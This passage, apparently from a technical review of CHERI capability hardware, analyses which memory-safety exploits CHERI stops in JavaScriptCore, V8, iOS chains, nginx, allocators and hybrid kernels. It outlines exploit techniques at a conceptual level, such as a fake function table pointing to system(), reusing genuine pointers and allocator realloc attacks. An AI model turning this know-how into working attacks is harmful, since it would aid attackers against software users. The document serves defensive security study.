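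The second experiment went further, but it began with a bug that the researchers had inserted themselves because none of the known vulnerabilities suited their purpose. Their August 2020 version of JavaScriptCore had no just-in-time compiler and no working garbage collection. The bug let a script keep using part of the stack after the function that owned it had returned. The script could then read and write much of the stack, though it could not forge a pointer.

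The researchers reached code execution using only genuine pointers. One of the engine's array operations copied memory with memmove(), so they could move pointers from the stack into an array without losing the tags. They followed those pointers until they found one to system(), a standard library function that runs commands. They considered swapping return addresses, but judged it difficult to find a useful combination. Instead, they built a fake copy of the table compiled code uses to find its functions, put the pointer to system() in it, and replaced a saved pointer to the real table with one to the fake. When the program later used the fake table, it ran their command, a simple network ping.

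This proves that code execution on CHERI does not require a forged pointer, but it is little indication of how often a real bug would give an attacker both access to a region full of pointers and a convenient way to copy them, as this one did. CheriBSD has since gained revocation, but revocation does not cover stack objects, so it would not have stopped this bug. A copying function that drops tags would have blocked the first step. An engine could also remove the permission to load and store capabilities from its pointers to such arrays, since scripts only need to store numbers in them.

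### The iOS exploits and attackers who adapt

Gutstein's eleven iOS exploits come closer to real attacks. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies previously unknown vulnerabilities, had published details of five chains used against iPhones. Each began when a victim visited a malicious website. The attacker took over JavaScriptCore first and eventually gained control of the kernel, in some chains by way of a more privileged process. CheriABI would have stopped all eleven, but at different points:

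| Initial bug | Exploits | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | kernel exploits in chains 1 and 4, sandbox escape in chain 3, one JavaScriptCore exploit | bounds, at the initial bug |
| Temporal or uninitialised memory | kernel exploits in chains 2, 3 and 5, sandbox escape in chain 4, one JavaScriptCore exploit | tags, when the attacker injects a data pointer |
| Temporal, followed by a spatial violation | one JavaScriptCore exploit | bounds, at the second step |
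| Compiler logic, followed by a spatial violation | one JavaScriptCore exploit | bounds, at the second step |

Project Zero mentioned seven JavaScriptCore exploits but described only three in enough detail to analyse. The other four used flaws in the just-in-time compiler, and Gutstein represented them with one similar exploit that Project Zero had documented elsewhere. The eleven are also not independent, because the kernel exploits in chains 3, 4 and 5 all finish with the same technique as chain 2's.

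The three JavaScriptCore results that depend on bounds also assume that the engine sets tight bounds, which the port did not do by default. But all eleven injected a pointer at some stage, so tags would have stopped them even without spatial safety.

That common dependence is also why Gutstein expects attackers to adapt, and the kernel exploit in chain 5 suggests how they might.

In that exploit, the attacker uses a temporal bug to make a kernel object overlap with memory that the attacker controls. The attacker changes some of the object's data, then makes a system call that causes the kernel to create a second object and link the two. The kernel writes those links itself, so on CHERI they would be valid pointers, stored in memory the attacker can access. The exploit injects false pointers only after this step, and CHERI would stop it at that point.

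Gutstein suggests that the attacker could instead trigger the bug again to gain control of the second object's memory too. The attacker could then change the data in both objects, move genuine kernel pointers between them, and destroy pointers or set them to null. Gutstein thinks it reasonable to expect that this would be enough to build an object that grants higher privileges. CheriBSD's kernel lacks temporal safety, so no existing protection would rule this out.

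This continuation is a sketch, not a working exploit. The same set of attacks offers some support for the general argument, because the attackers had already adapted to earlier defences. One JavaScriptCore exploit first gained limited access to memory, then used it to disable newer heap protections. The exploit that Gutstein used as a stand-in got around Arm's pointer authentication, which adds a cryptographic check to pointers. Microsoft's second experiment shows that genuine pointers can be enough for an attack, at least when the bug gives the attacker a lot of power. However, the repeated use of one kernel technique suggests that attackers save a lot of effort by reusing what works, and CHERI would block that technique for all of them at once. Skilled attackers would probably adapt, but nobody has measured how much effort that would take.

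### When the compiler makes the mistake

Just-in-time compilers can turn a logic error into a type confusion. JavaScript variables can hold any type of value, and checking the type at every operation is slow, so the compiler leaves out checks that appear unnecessary given the types a function normally receives. Suppose it has confirmed that an array holds only numbers, and the script then calls a function that puts an object in the array. If the compiler wrongly treats the call as having no such effect, the machine code still treats every element as a number.

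For comparison, Groß (2025), in *JS Engine Security in 2025*, describes a simpler bug in which a function checks that an index is below 100 but not that it is at least 0, so an index of −1 reads memory before the array. An ordinary compiler can prevent this by automatically inserting a complete check. In the earlier array example, the error is in the compiler's own analysis, so having it insert another check may not help.

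CHERI still checks every memory access in the compiled code. If the code reaches outside an object, the processor stops the access, provided the engine has set tight bounds. If the code mistakes a number for a pointer and uses it to access memory, the missing tag causes a fault. But if the code mistakes one object for another and stays within bounds, the hardware allows the access.

The compiler also becomes part of the trusted computing base. In JavaScriptCore, both the interpreter and just-in-time compiled code work directly with the broad capability for the stack, so someone has to verify that neither uses it to cross from one object into another. Sealed return addresses did not work in the port at first because the engine read from return addresses and used them to modify compiled code. Gutstein fixed both problems, but one fix requires the compiler to keep a powerful capability to its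 whole region of executable memory.

CHERI does offer a clean solution to another old problem, that of just-in-time compilers, which have to write code and then run it. Memory that is both writable and executable is very useful to an attacker. Gutstein and the Microsoft researchers both describe using separate capabilities for writing and running code. The engine runs code through a capability that does not permit writing, and only one small copying function holds the capability that does.

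### V8 and Chromium

Most of this work concerns Apple's engine. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chromium browser, is a larger target, with about two million lines of C++ and six just-in-time compilers. *Porting V8 to CHERI* (Stolfa, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 19 critical memory-safety vulnerabilities in V8 in the year from July 2023.

The CHERI port of V8 could run a good amount of JavaScript from real websites, but was incomplete in March 2025. In V8's JavaScript test suite, 479 of 5,302 tests failed with just-in-time compilation on, compared with 122 of 5,294 with it off. The port did not support Maglev, one of V8's newer compilers, and work on WebAssembly, a low-level format for running programs in browsers, had not begun. Tightening the bounds on all JavaScript objects was also left as future work, so four years after that talk, the port still had some version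 of the weakness that made Microsoft's first exploit possible.

V8 normally saves memory by compressing each pointer to a JavaScript object into a 31-bit integer, but Stolfa and colleagues turned compression off to make full use of capabilities. They hope to support it later. Gutstein considered a similar scheme for JavaScriptCore and warned that a heap reached through integers would lose the protection of capabilities. An attacker could then forge references within that heap again.

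By mid-2026 the wider Chromium port had taken roughly 18 staff-months, and Davis described it as close to functional browsing. The version that people can easily install is less ambitious, and CheriBSD (2026) supplies it in a package of "hybrid extras", separately from its main pure-capability desktop. Moore and Watson report that, of the thousands of C and C++ programs they tested, only V8 needed source changes to run with each library in its own compartment. The changes were fewer than 300 lines and concerned garbage collection and just-in-time compilation.

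V8 bugs are also taking less work to exploit on conventional machines. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security company Calif, describes how three people working part-time found several V8 bugs and completed a chain of exploits for Windows in May 2026. The company estimates that a leading full-time team would previously have needed six months to a year. None of these exploits targeted CHERI, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to adapt recent V8 exploits to the CHERI port of V8.

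### Adding type checks

CHERI can enforce some types if developers opt in. A component can give other code a sealed pointer to keep and hand back. If that code returns the wrong kind of sealed pointer, unsealing it fails. CHERIoT's *introducing sealed types* (2025) presents this as a way to make opaque types, whose contents are hidden from the code that holds them.

Sealed types need not match the programming language's types one for one. CHERIoT (2025) gives the example of an earlier project that protected Java objects passed to native code. The project used only three hardware types, one of them for all Java objects, and relied on type information inside each object for finer distinctions. Sealing works well at the boundary between two components, but a component must unseal an object to read or change it, and an ordinary mistaken conversion is then as easy as it would be without sealing.

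Compilers can check some of those conversions in software. Badoux, Toffalini and colleagues built type++, a version of C++ that stores type information in objects so that a running program can check conversions from a general class to a more specific one. They changed 314 of about two million lines of code in benchmark programs. The checks slowed the programs by about 1% and exposed 122 type confusions, 62 of them new. *type++* (2025) reports that the checks covered 89.7% of such conversions in Chromium and slowed a browser benchmark by 1.42%.

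type++ does not depend on CHERI, and the two would cover different mistakes. CHERI would catch forged pointers and accesses outside an object, while type++ would catch many of the wrong conversions between C++ classes. Neither would cover conversions between structures in C, which is what most kernels are written in, or a wrong assumption in code that a just-in-time compiler produces.

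## Freed and uninitialised memory

Type confusion often begins when a program uses an old pointer to a freed object to access whatever the allocator has since put in the same memory. CheriBSD's revocation prevents this on the heap, but old pointers keep working for some time after the program frees the object, and several kinds of memory have no revocation.

### Between free and reuse

When a program calls free(), CheriBSD puts the memory in quarantine, where the allocator cannot reuse it, and marks it in a bitmap. Once the quarantine reaches a set size, the kernel sweeps through the process's memory and clears the tag of every capability that points to a quarantined block. The allocator gets the memory back only after this sweep. According to CheriBSD's *Heap temporal memory safety*, the allocator and the kernel share a count of completed sweeps so that no memory leaves quarantine too early.

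Sweeping after every call to free() would be far too slow, so an old pointer keeps its tag, bounds and permissions until the next sweep, and the processor accepts it. *PoisonCap* (Wang, Rugg and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes use after free (any access to an object that the program has freed) from use after reallocation (an access once the memory has a new owner). CheriBSD prevents only use after reallocation, a limitation that *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) also describes.

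During this gap, an attacker may be able to read the freed object's contents, or change them if the program keeps using the object. Quarantine prevents the usual next step in an exploit, which is to get the allocator to reuse the memory for something else. How long the gap lasts depends on the program. A server that frees a record at startup and then frees little else could leave that record readable for a long time.

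### Four bugs in nginx

The version of nginx from DARPA's contest has four planted bugs that involve freed memory. Tests on CheriBSD with revocation turned on produced one real disclosure and three much weaker results.

In the disclosure, CPV11, nginx keeps a record that points to descriptions of the host's processor, memory and operating system. It fills in this record at startup. If the administrator has not enabled remote administration, nginx then frees the record but keeps its pointer to it. On a later request for the host details, nginx follows that pointer without checking the setting again.

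On CheriBSD the request succeeds. The record is still in quarantine with its contents intact and the pointer is still valid, so nginx reads the three descriptions and returns them. (nginx gets the details from Linux-style system files that FreeBSD doesn't provide by default, so an attacker on a default system might learn only "Unknown CPU".) The attack needs no forged pointer, no overflow and no reuse of memory. If a sweep had already run, the same request would cause a fault.

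Davis lists CPV11 as a bug that CHERI mitigates, noting that some information still leaks. "Mitigates" seems generous, because the planted bug was a disclosure of host details, which still happens. CHERI does stop the attacker from placing another object in the record's memory and reading that instead.

CPV9 is a bug in nginx's linked list of banned addresses. When nginx removes the first entry, it frees the entry but leaves the head of the list pointing to it. nginx fills the entry with zeros before freeing it, so the next request that consults the list finds a null pointer and the worker process crashes. To do more than crash the worker, an attacker would need another object to reuse the entry's memory and supply a usable pointer, but revocation invalidates the head pointer before that can happen. CPV9 doesn't leak data as CPV11 does, largely because nginx clears the list entry but not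 the host record.

The other two bugs lead to double frees, in which a program frees the same block twice. On a conventional machine, this can make the allocator give the same memory to two objects. In CPV10, whenever a client sends a duplicate Prefer header, nginx frees its saved copy of the header but keeps the pointer, so another duplicate frees the copy again. In CPV17, nginx's mail code closes a connection and frees its memory, then tries to send an error message over the same connection. Sending fails because the connection is closed, and the error handling closes and frees the connection again.

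CheriBSD's quarantine software checks the bitmap to detect when a program frees a block that is already in quarantine. In version 24.05 it ignored the second free(), and since version 25.03 it has stopped the program. Because this protection comes from the allocator software rather than the processor, Li and colleagues count all 14 double frees in their sample of kernel vulnerabilities as bugs that CHERI does not block.

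Davis also notes that the verdicts on CPV9, CPV11 and CPV17 required an analysis of nginx's own code. The fault is enough to reach a verdict on an overflow past the end of an object, but a verdict on a use after free depends on what the program does with the freed object before the next sweep. The results for nginx are therefore little guide to other programs.

### Memory without revocation

CheriBSD's revocation covers memory from the system allocator, malloc(). CTSRD-CHERI's *Revocation APIs* explains that other allocators need their own support for revocation, and that revocation is configurable, so a program can check whether it is on.

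When a program recycles memory inside a pool, it does not call the system allocator's free(), so nothing enters quarantine. An old pointer can then reach a new object, which revocation is supposed to prevent. Wang and colleagues list such vulnerabilities in the Apache web server (CVE-2019-0196) and the file server ProFTPD (CVE-2020-9273), as well as a bug in the database PostgreSQL, and judge that CHERI would stop none of them. Narrower bounds are easy to add at every level of allocation, but revocation is harder to add. CheriBSD can handle revocation at only one level because it has one bitmap and a single permission bit to tell the allocator's own pointers from the application's.

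Stack objects have no quarantine either. If a function stores a pointer to one of its local variables in a longer-lived object, the pointer stays valid after the function returns, and the next function call reuses the memory. Microsoft's second JavaScriptCore exploit depended on this kind of bug. Compilers warn when a function directly returns a pointer to a local variable, but they generally miss pointers that escape through a heap object or a global variable.

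Global variables usually exist for as long as the program runs, so their lifetimes matter mainly when part of the program can be unloaded, as kernel drivers routinely are. In CVE-2023-35829, Linux unloaded a video decoder driver without cancelling work the driver had scheduled, and the kernel later accessed the unloaded driver's data. Li and colleagues point out that revocation would not help because it does not cover pointers to global data.

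The largest omission is the kernel's own heap, which lacks revocation. Of the 439 kernel vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues studied, 113 were uses after free, many of them due to race conditions. They estimate that CHERI would block 61% of the 439 with kernel revocation and 35% without it. Revocation is hard to add because kernels allocate and free memory very frequently. Linux's network code, for instance, allocates memory for every packet, and sweeps would interrupt that work. Li and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether a practical scheme is possible.

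The CheriBSD kernel does not appear to have gained revocation since that study. CheriBSD 24.05 made the pure-capability kernel the default, but that provides spatial safety, and the release notes describe temporal safety as a user-level feature. The notes for CheriBSD 26.07, published in July 2026, list many additions but not kernel revocation. In June 2026, Davis reviewed recent FreeBSD security advisories and marked those that temporal safety would fix as fixed only "hypothetically".

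Standard FreeBSD is taking the same approach. A 2026 AsiaBSDCon paper describes a plan for spatial safety in both the kernel and user programs, but heap temporal safety in user programs only. The CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD* schedules the temporal-safety patches for March to June 2027 and the release for December 2027. Linux is further behind, and the CHERI Alliance lists temporal safety there as a research topic even for user programs, with no feasibility study.

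### Pointers that stop working at once

Several research designs from 2026 try to disable old pointers as soon as the program frees an object. *PICASSO* (2026) gives each heap allocation an identifier, called a colour, which every pointer to that allocation carries. A table in memory holds one validity bit for each colour, and the processor checks the bit at every access. When the program frees the allocation, the allocator flips the bit, and every copy of the pointer stops working. The allocator can then reuse the memory without a quarantine.

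*FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the stack. When a function starts, its stack pointer receives a new colour, which every pointer to a local variable inherits. When the function returns, the colour becomes invalid, so any pointer that escaped can no longer be used.

Programs call functions far more often than they allocate heap memory, and a capability's colour can take only about two million values. The compiler therefore colours only those functions from which a stack pointer might escape. In a video-encoding benchmark, that was 13 of 517 functions. FRESCO also divides memory into segments, each with its own set of two million colours.

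FRESCO caught every faulty program in a set of 1,214 standard tests for double frees, uses after free and returned stack addresses, without a false alarm on the corrected versions. It also caught the access to a dead stack frame in Microsoft's exploit. The costs compare as follows:

| Workload | FRESCO (heap and stack) | PICASSO (heap) | CheriBSD's current revocation (heap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC benchmarks, running time | about 4% longer | about 5% longer | about 11% longer |
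| SQLite database, running time | about 10% longer | about 8% longer | about 11% longer |
| PostgreSQL, transactions per second | 13.8% fewer | 6.2% fewer | 23.1% fewer |
| gRPC server, requests per second | 16.7% fewer | 2.9% fewer | 15.6% fewer |

FRESCO's overhead is roughly the same as that of CheriBSD's existing protection, or lower, and it covers more. It also avoids the worst delays from CheriBSD's sweeps, which made the slowest 1% of transactions in the PostgreSQL test take more than four times as long as normal. Memory use is a weaker point. FRESCO used about 18% more memory on the SPEC benchmarks and about 90% more on SQLite, though the increase with current revocation was 99%. All these figures come from a prototype processor running at 25 MHz on reprogrammable hardware, so they are only a rough guide to a commercial chip.

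Gülmez and colleagues call the result complete temporal safety, by which they mean it works however a pointer escapes. But all local variables in one function call share a colour, so FRESCO misses a pointer to a variable in an inner block that has ended before the function returns. The design also depends on a trusted compiler and allocator, and it does not stop most reads of uninitialised memory.

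PoisonCap takes a different approach that suits memory pools. The allocator fills freed memory with special marker values, and the processor blocks access through any pointer whose bounds are too narrow to contain the whole freed block. An allocator's own pointers have wider bounds, so it can still manage the memory. Wang and colleagues added this to one of SQLite's internal allocators. PoisonCap does not cover the stack. In the prototype, if a program writes to freed memory and reads it back immediately, the read can still succeed.

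The embedded variant, CHERIoT, already goes further than CheriBSD. Its processor checks each capability against the revocation bitmap when a program loads it from memory, and software can make stack pointers that cannot be stored on the heap or in global variables. Gülmez and colleagues object that restricting stack pointers this way departs from the C standard, and that nobody knows how much existing code would tolerate it.

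### Old contents in new memory

A program that reads newly allocated memory before writing to it gets whatever data was last stored there. Capability bounds don't prevent this, because the program is reading its own memory. The read may leak a password or key. Even the unused padding between the fields of a structure can leak data, as in the Linux vulnerability CVE-2016-4482.

On CHERI, the leftover contents can also include working pointers. Suppose one component stores a pointer to an encryption key in a buffer, then frees the buffer but keeps the key. Revocation invalidates old pointers to the buffer but not the pointer inside it, because the key is still in use. If the allocator then gives the buffer to another component without clearing it, that component receives a valid capability to the key, which grants access that a leftover address on a conventional machine would not grant by itself.

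These bugs are common enough to affect estimates of CHERI's protection. *Mon CHÉRI* reports that 12 percentage points of Microsoft's 67% upper estimate depend on protection against uninitialised reads, and another 24 on revocation. Li and colleagues found 31 uninitialised reads in their kernel sample and judged that CHERI would block none of them.

The simple remedy is to fill memory with zeros, which erases old data and clears the tags of old capabilities. If the allocator does this when the program frees the memory, it also removes much of the danger from the quarantine gap. In CPV11, nginx would have found null pointers in the host record and crashed instead of disclosing the details. But zeroing takes time, so Linux and FreeBSD skip it by default. *Mon CHÉRI* notes that security analyses of CHERI generally assume zeroing, while Wang and colleagues report that some research allocators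 for CHERI don't do it.

Zeroing also hides the bug. The program continues with a zero it never wrote, which it may interpret as meaningful, for example as a sign that an optional pointer is absent. Wang and colleagues cite recent vulnerabilities in two image libraries, OpenJPEG and libjxl, where zeroed memory would still make the program take the wrong code path.

*Mon CHÉRI* proposes catching the read instead, with what it calls conditional capabilities. These carry an extra bound that marks how much of the memory the program has written. For example, the program may at first write to a new 64-byte buffer but not read it. After it writes the first 16 bytes, it may read those 16, but trying to read the next byte causes a fault. Once it has filled all 64 bytes, the capability behaves like any other. The extra bound is part of the pointer, not the memory, so the compiler has to keep it up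 to date as the program runs.

In more than 1,000 standard test cases, conditional capabilities caught every vulnerable read. They also stopped six programs that the tests classed as safe but that did read uninitialised memory, without harmful effects. They slowed a benchmark for small processors by about 3.5% on top of CHERI's own overhead. PoisonCap offers a similar but coarser check for the heap. It blocks new memory until the program writes to it, but writing even one byte opens the surrounding 16-byte block and fills the rest with zeros.

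### How allocators give access back

An allocator can also give an attacker more access than it should. In *Picking a CHERI Allocator*, Bramley, Jacob and colleagues (2023) tested this on CheriBSD 22.12. In their scenario, a trustworthy part of a program allocates memory and passes it to attacker-controlled code, which then makes ordinary calls to the allocator.

Most of the problems come from realloc(), which changes a block's size. No code can widen a capability, so to enlarge a block in place, the allocator has to create a new pointer from its own capability to a larger region. If it does this carelessly, the caller gets back more access than it had before.

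| Attack | What the attacker gains | Vulnerable allocators | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink a block, then enlarge it | Data that shrinking had put out of reach | jemalloc, dlmalloc, libmalloc-simple | Zero the excess when shrinking |
| Resize a block through a pointer without write permission | Write permission | jemalloc, dlmalloc, a minimal CHERI-aware allocator | Never return more permissions than the caller had |
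| Resize a block through a pointer without a tag | A valid pointer | None | Check the tag |
| Free a block, then request another of the same size | The old contents | jemalloc, libmalloc-simple | Zero freed memory; revocation for the general problem |
| Request sizes that the bounds format has to round | A pointer that overlaps another block | A minimal allocator with no CHERI changes | Allow for rounding |

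jemalloc, CheriBSD's default, was vulnerable to three of the five attacks. Only snmalloc, an allocator from Microsoft, resisted all of them, and Bramley and colleagues needed a newer version than the one CheriBSD's build tool supplied, because a bug in the older one prevented a clear result on overlapping blocks. Even where every attack failed, the reason was not always a deliberate check. Several allocators given an untagged pointer simply crashed when they tried to use it.

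User programs have gained revocation by default since those tests, and version 25.03 made it faster and more stable, according to CheriBSD (2025). That version also has a build option, off by default, that places malloc() and the quarantine software in their own compartments, which keeps their capabilities to the entire heap away from the rest of the C library.

With revocation on, jemalloc no longer reuses a freed block immediately, so the simplest form of the free-and-request attack should fail. A later allocation could still expose the old contents if nothing clears them. The two successful attacks through realloc() are harder to judge. They depend on the allocator resizing a block in place, and would fail if it always moved the data to a new block with fresh permissions. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the comparison on a newer release.

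## Hybrid code and software that creates capabilities

The protections described so far apply only to pointers that are capabilities. Hybrid code mostly uses plain pointers, limited only by the default data capability. Davis notes that this lets existing software run unmodified on a CHERI machine. But Watson, Richardson and colleagues (2025) write in the web version of the *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* that hybrid code provides "little or no memory protection", and they don't recommend it for general use. The Linux news site LWN reports similar advice from Carl Shaw, who works on the CHERI port of Linux at the chip designer Codasip.

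### Two pointers to the same buffer

This hybrid program has a plain pointer `p` and an annotated pointer `q`, both to the start of the same 16-byte buffer:

```c
char left[16], right[16];   /* suppose right directly follows left */
char *p = left;             /* plain pointer */
char * __capability q =     /* capability, narrowed to 16 bytes */
    cheri_bounds_set((__cheri_tocap char * __capability)p, 16);

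p[16] = 'x';                /* overwrites right[0] */
q[16] = 'x';                /* bounds fault */
```

Suppose `left` starts at address 4,096 and `right` at 4,112, and the default data capability covers every address from 0 up to 1,000,000. Both writes target address 4,112. The processor checks the write through `p` against the default data capability, which covers 4,112, so the write succeeds and corrupts `right`. It checks the write through `q` against the pointer's own bounds, which end just before 4,112, so the program stops with a fault.

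If an attacker uses another bug to change `p` to 500,000, the program will write to address 500,000, because any number within the default data capability works as a pointer. Overwriting `q` with a number, by contrast, clears its tag.

The annotation on `q` restricts only accesses through `q`. Other code can still change the buffer through `p`, or through any other plain pointer. Revocation doesn't help with plain pointers either, because a sweep finds pointers by their tags, and plain pointers are untagged integers.

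Most hybrid processes have a default data capability that spans the whole process, since old code may keep its data anywhere. A plain pointer is then about as dangerous as on a conventional machine. CheriABI avoids this by setting the default data capability to null.

### Crossing between plain pointers and capabilities

Converting a capability to a plain pointer keeps the address and discards the bounds, permissions and tag. If a program passes a narrowed capability to a function that expects a plain pointer, the function can reach everything the default data capability covers.

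Converting an integer pointer `p` to a capability is riskier than the reverse. The program combines the address in `p` with the authority of the default data capability. The result has a valid tag and, unless the code narrows it, the full range of the default data capability. If an attacker chose the address in `p`, the program creates a valid capability to that address. Pure-capability code has no equivalent conversion because it has no default authority to combine with an address.

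Watson and colleagues explain that pure-capability programs cannot link directly to old compiled libraries, partly because the two kinds of code use pointers of different sizes. A structure containing a pointer therefore has a different layout in each. Developers can recompile the library, write code that translates between the two, or run the old software in a separate process.

CheriBSD can run both pure-capability and hybrid processes. In an example from CheriBSD's *Userlevel process environments*, the remote-login server sshd runs as pure-capability code and the command shell bash runs as hybrid code. Capability checks would apply to an overflow in sshd, but generally not to the same kind of bug in bash. The usual separation between processes still applies, so bash can't directly access sshd's memory.

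The kernel also has to translate pointers when a hybrid program makes a system call, since the program supplies only an integer. In Davis's example of a call that passes a structure of known size, the kernel builds a capability from the integer and the caller's default data capability, then narrows it to the size of the structure. For a file path, the kernel sets the bounds to the maximum path length, which can include memory after a short name. For an ordinary string, whose length the kernel doesn't know in advance, the capability keeps the bounds of the default data capability. Davis describes these bounds as best effort. They provide some protection against kernel bugs, but often rely on lengths that the program supplied.

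### A hybrid kernel under protected programs

A pure-capability program can run on a hybrid kernel, as it originally did in CheriBSD. Li and colleagues report that CheriBSD's developers concentrated their annotations on the boundary between the kernel and user programs and left most pointers inside the kernel plain.

Suppose a protected program asks such a kernel to read 100 bytes into a 50-byte buffer. The kernel has an annotated pointer to the buffer, with the program's own bounds, so the copy faults before it writes past them. But if the kernel overflows one of its internal buffers through a plain pointer, the write can reach a neighbouring kernel object. An attacker who exploits that bug can take over the kernel and gain control of the memory of every program it manages.

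A pure-capability program running on a hybrid kernel is protected, but it depends on a kernel that lacks the same protection. Morello Linux still has this design. CHERI Alliance's *Prior work on Linux adaptation* describes a hybrid kernel that can run simple pure-capability programs, while the Debian system supplied with it runs as ordinary 64-bit Arm code.

### When the default data capability makes a sandbox

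Hybrid code can help isolate software if the default data capability covers only a small region. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* describes restricting both this capability and the program-counter capability, which limits where the processor can fetch instructions. An old image decoder, for example, could run with access to only its own code and a 64 MB block of memory. Microsoft compares the result to WebAssembly, which also confines a program to its own memory, but this method works on existing native code.

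An overflow in the decoder could still corrupt anything in the 64 MB block, including the decoder's own pointers, but it could not directly reach the browser or document viewer that called the decoder. Confining an old library this way is a sensible alternative to rewriting it, provided the caller treats everything in the block as untrusted.

The sandbox also fails if code inside it can obtain a capability to memory outside. Microsoft defines a compartment as all the memory reachable from the capabilities in its registers, either directly or through other capabilities. Storing a single outside pointer in a list that the sandbox can read may therefore break the isolation. The host can reduce this risk by removing the default data capability's permission to load capabilities and by not leaving useful capabilities in registers.

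The host also has to restrict system calls. CheriBSD derives a hybrid program's pointer arguments from the thread's default data capability. A narrow capability therefore limits the memory the program can ask the kernel to access, but it does not stop the program from opening a file or sending data over a network.

### Software that holds wide capabilities

Pure-capability systems also contain code with very broad authority. Since no code can widen a capability, any software that creates narrow capabilities must start with a wider one, as the heap allocator and the runtime linker do.

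Li and colleagues explain that the CheriBSD kernel receives root capabilities early in the boot process. Together, these cover all of the kernel's and user programs' address spaces and allow the kernel to create sentries. The kernel is supposed to narrow them to particular objects before passing them to other code, but some of its subsystems keep very wide capabilities.

One example is the direct map, a region of virtual memory through which the kernel can reach all physical memory. A driver may know the physical address of a device's control registers but need an ordinary pointer to use them. The macro `PHYS_TO_DMAP` converts the address, but it takes no length, so it returns a capability to the entire direct map whether the driver needs 64 bytes or several pages.

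If the driver then uses a bad array index, the processor will allow access to any physical memory in the map. CheriBSD's developers added a second macro, `PHYS_TO_DMAP_PAGE`, that limits the capability to one page, typically 4,096 bytes. Li and colleagues counted 401 uses of the original macro, of which the developers had converted 107 to the narrower version. The other 294, nearly three quarters, had not been converted. Even the converted uses may allow access to neighbouring registers or data in the same page.

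These 294 uses are better read as places where developers should look for excessive authority than as a count of vulnerabilities. Some kernel code may need access to more than one page, and an attacker would still need a bug that misused the resulting pointer. Li and colleagues judged that CHERI would block all 94 out-of-bounds accesses in their sample of kernel vulnerabilities, so they found no real case in which the direct map defeated the bounds check.

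The virtual-machine monitor bhyve is another place to look. It has its own root capabilities with wide access to virtual memory.

### When software sets the wrong length

Software can also create an overly broad capability by narrowing a wide one to the wrong length. According to RISC-V International, the instructions that set bounds take the pointer's current address as the lower bound and a number supplied by software as the length. The processor checks that the new range fits inside the old one, but it has no record of the intended object's length.

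Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with the kernel code that starts a program. This code creates a capability to a space on the new process's stack and uses it to copy the program's path there. It calculates the length by counting the path's characters and adding one for the terminating zero byte, so the correct length for `/bin/ls` is eight bytes.

If software mistakenly requested a length of 80 bytes and the wider stack capability had room, the processor would create a valid 80-byte capability. A later read of the twentieth byte would pass every check, even though the path ended at the eighth. The processor would reject the request only if the new bounds extended beyond the original capability or the compressed format couldn't represent them exactly. A different instruction can round the bounds outward, but not beyond the original capability.

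This mistake would probably do little harm, because the extra memory belongs to the new process anyway. A similar mistake with a capability to kernel memory could be much more serious. Li and colleagues describe such errors as hypothetical and don't identify an actual vulnerability. But an attacker who controls a length may be able to make trusted code create an excessive capability without forging a pointer or damaging a tag.

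Developers can limit the damage by narrowing capabilities in stages. If code first restricts a root capability to one page and later miscalculates an object's length, the resulting capability still can't extend beyond that page.

### Paths around the program's own checks

Programs often ask the kernel to access memory for them. The kernel has authority over far more memory than the caller, which makes it a potential confused deputy. CheriABI addresses this by having the program pass its own capability to the kernel, which uses it for the access. A request to read beyond a buffer fails even if the kernel has another capability that would permit it.

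CheriABI also restricts requests to change memory mappings. When a program reserves address space, the kernel returns a capability to that reservation. To replace or remove part of the mapping later, the program must present a suitable capability, and one operation can't cover two reservations. Without these rules, code could make the kernel change memory that the code had no pointer to.

Some optimised transfers are an exception. Davis explains that the kernel checks the capability's bounds and permissions, then maps the memory pages for direct access. The original bounds no longer constrain each access, so the kernel's code has to stay within the approved range.

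Debuggers use the kernel or a hardware connection to get access not normally available through the program being inspected. They can read the program's memory and registers, and may also change them, without exploiting an overflow or stealing one of its pointers. Gutstein's threat model excludes debugging interfaces, so operators of a real system have to decide who may use them and turn off any they don't need.

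Network cards, disks and graphics processors can also bypass the processor's checks. They often use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read or write memory without the processor carrying out each load or store. A program's capability bounds don't apply to those transfers. Many computers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) to limit which pages a device can reach, but the operating system has to configure it correctly. Thunderclap, a 2019 study that Gutstein also worked on, examined vulnerabilities in how operating systems use IOMMUs against untrustworthy devices.

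A malicious device can attack a driver by sending false data. In CVE-2020-7459, a USB network adapter could supply a packet length that made FreeBSD write past the end of a buffer. The processor performs that write, so CHERI can stop it if the buffer's capability has the right bounds. If a device writes directly to the wrong physical address, the driver's capability does not stop the write.

Tags should still make it hard for a device to forge pointers, because an ordinary device write over a pointer should clear the pointer's tag, like any other data write. But the device could read secrets or change plain data such as a user ID.

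### What current systems run

Developers are moving towards pure-capability kernels, but hybrid programs remain common. Hybrid mode is an optional extension in the RISC-V specification, so some future processors may not support it. CHERIoT probably won't use it. Anderson (2026) knew of no such plans when reviewing the compiler patch *Add support for RVY loads/stores*.

CHERI Linux has moved away from hybrid code. *CHERI Linux* (Shaw, April 2025) describes a pure-capability kernel and user environment that began with Morello Linux's hybrid code. The changes affected 4,133 files and added about 115,000 lines. The Capable Hub reports that Codasip's RISC-V version became publicly available in late 2025.

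| System | Kernel | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| CheriBSD 26.07 | Pure-capability by default | Both kinds; Chromium comes in the hybrid package |
| FreeBSD with CHERI patches, June 2026 | Pure-capability | Ordinary FreeBSD programs; pure-capability programs from CheriBSD also run |
| CHERI Linux | Pure-capability | Pure-capability |
| Morello Linux | Hybrid | Ordinary Arm programs and simple pure-capability programs |

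The FreeBSD work reverses the older arrangement by running unprotected programs on a protected kernel. According to Davis, by June 2026 it could start a complete multi-user system on Morello and RISC-V with FreeBSD's existing programs. This arrangement protects the kernel against many of its own memory bugs, but an overflow inside one of those programs can still succeed.

The CHERI Alliance compares supporting pure-capability programs on a hybrid kernel to running 64-bit programs on a 32-bit kernel, which is possible but ideally unnecessary. CheriBSD has kept its hybrid kernel mainly for performance comparisons, and the Alliance hopes Linux can eventually drop support for a hybrid kernel.

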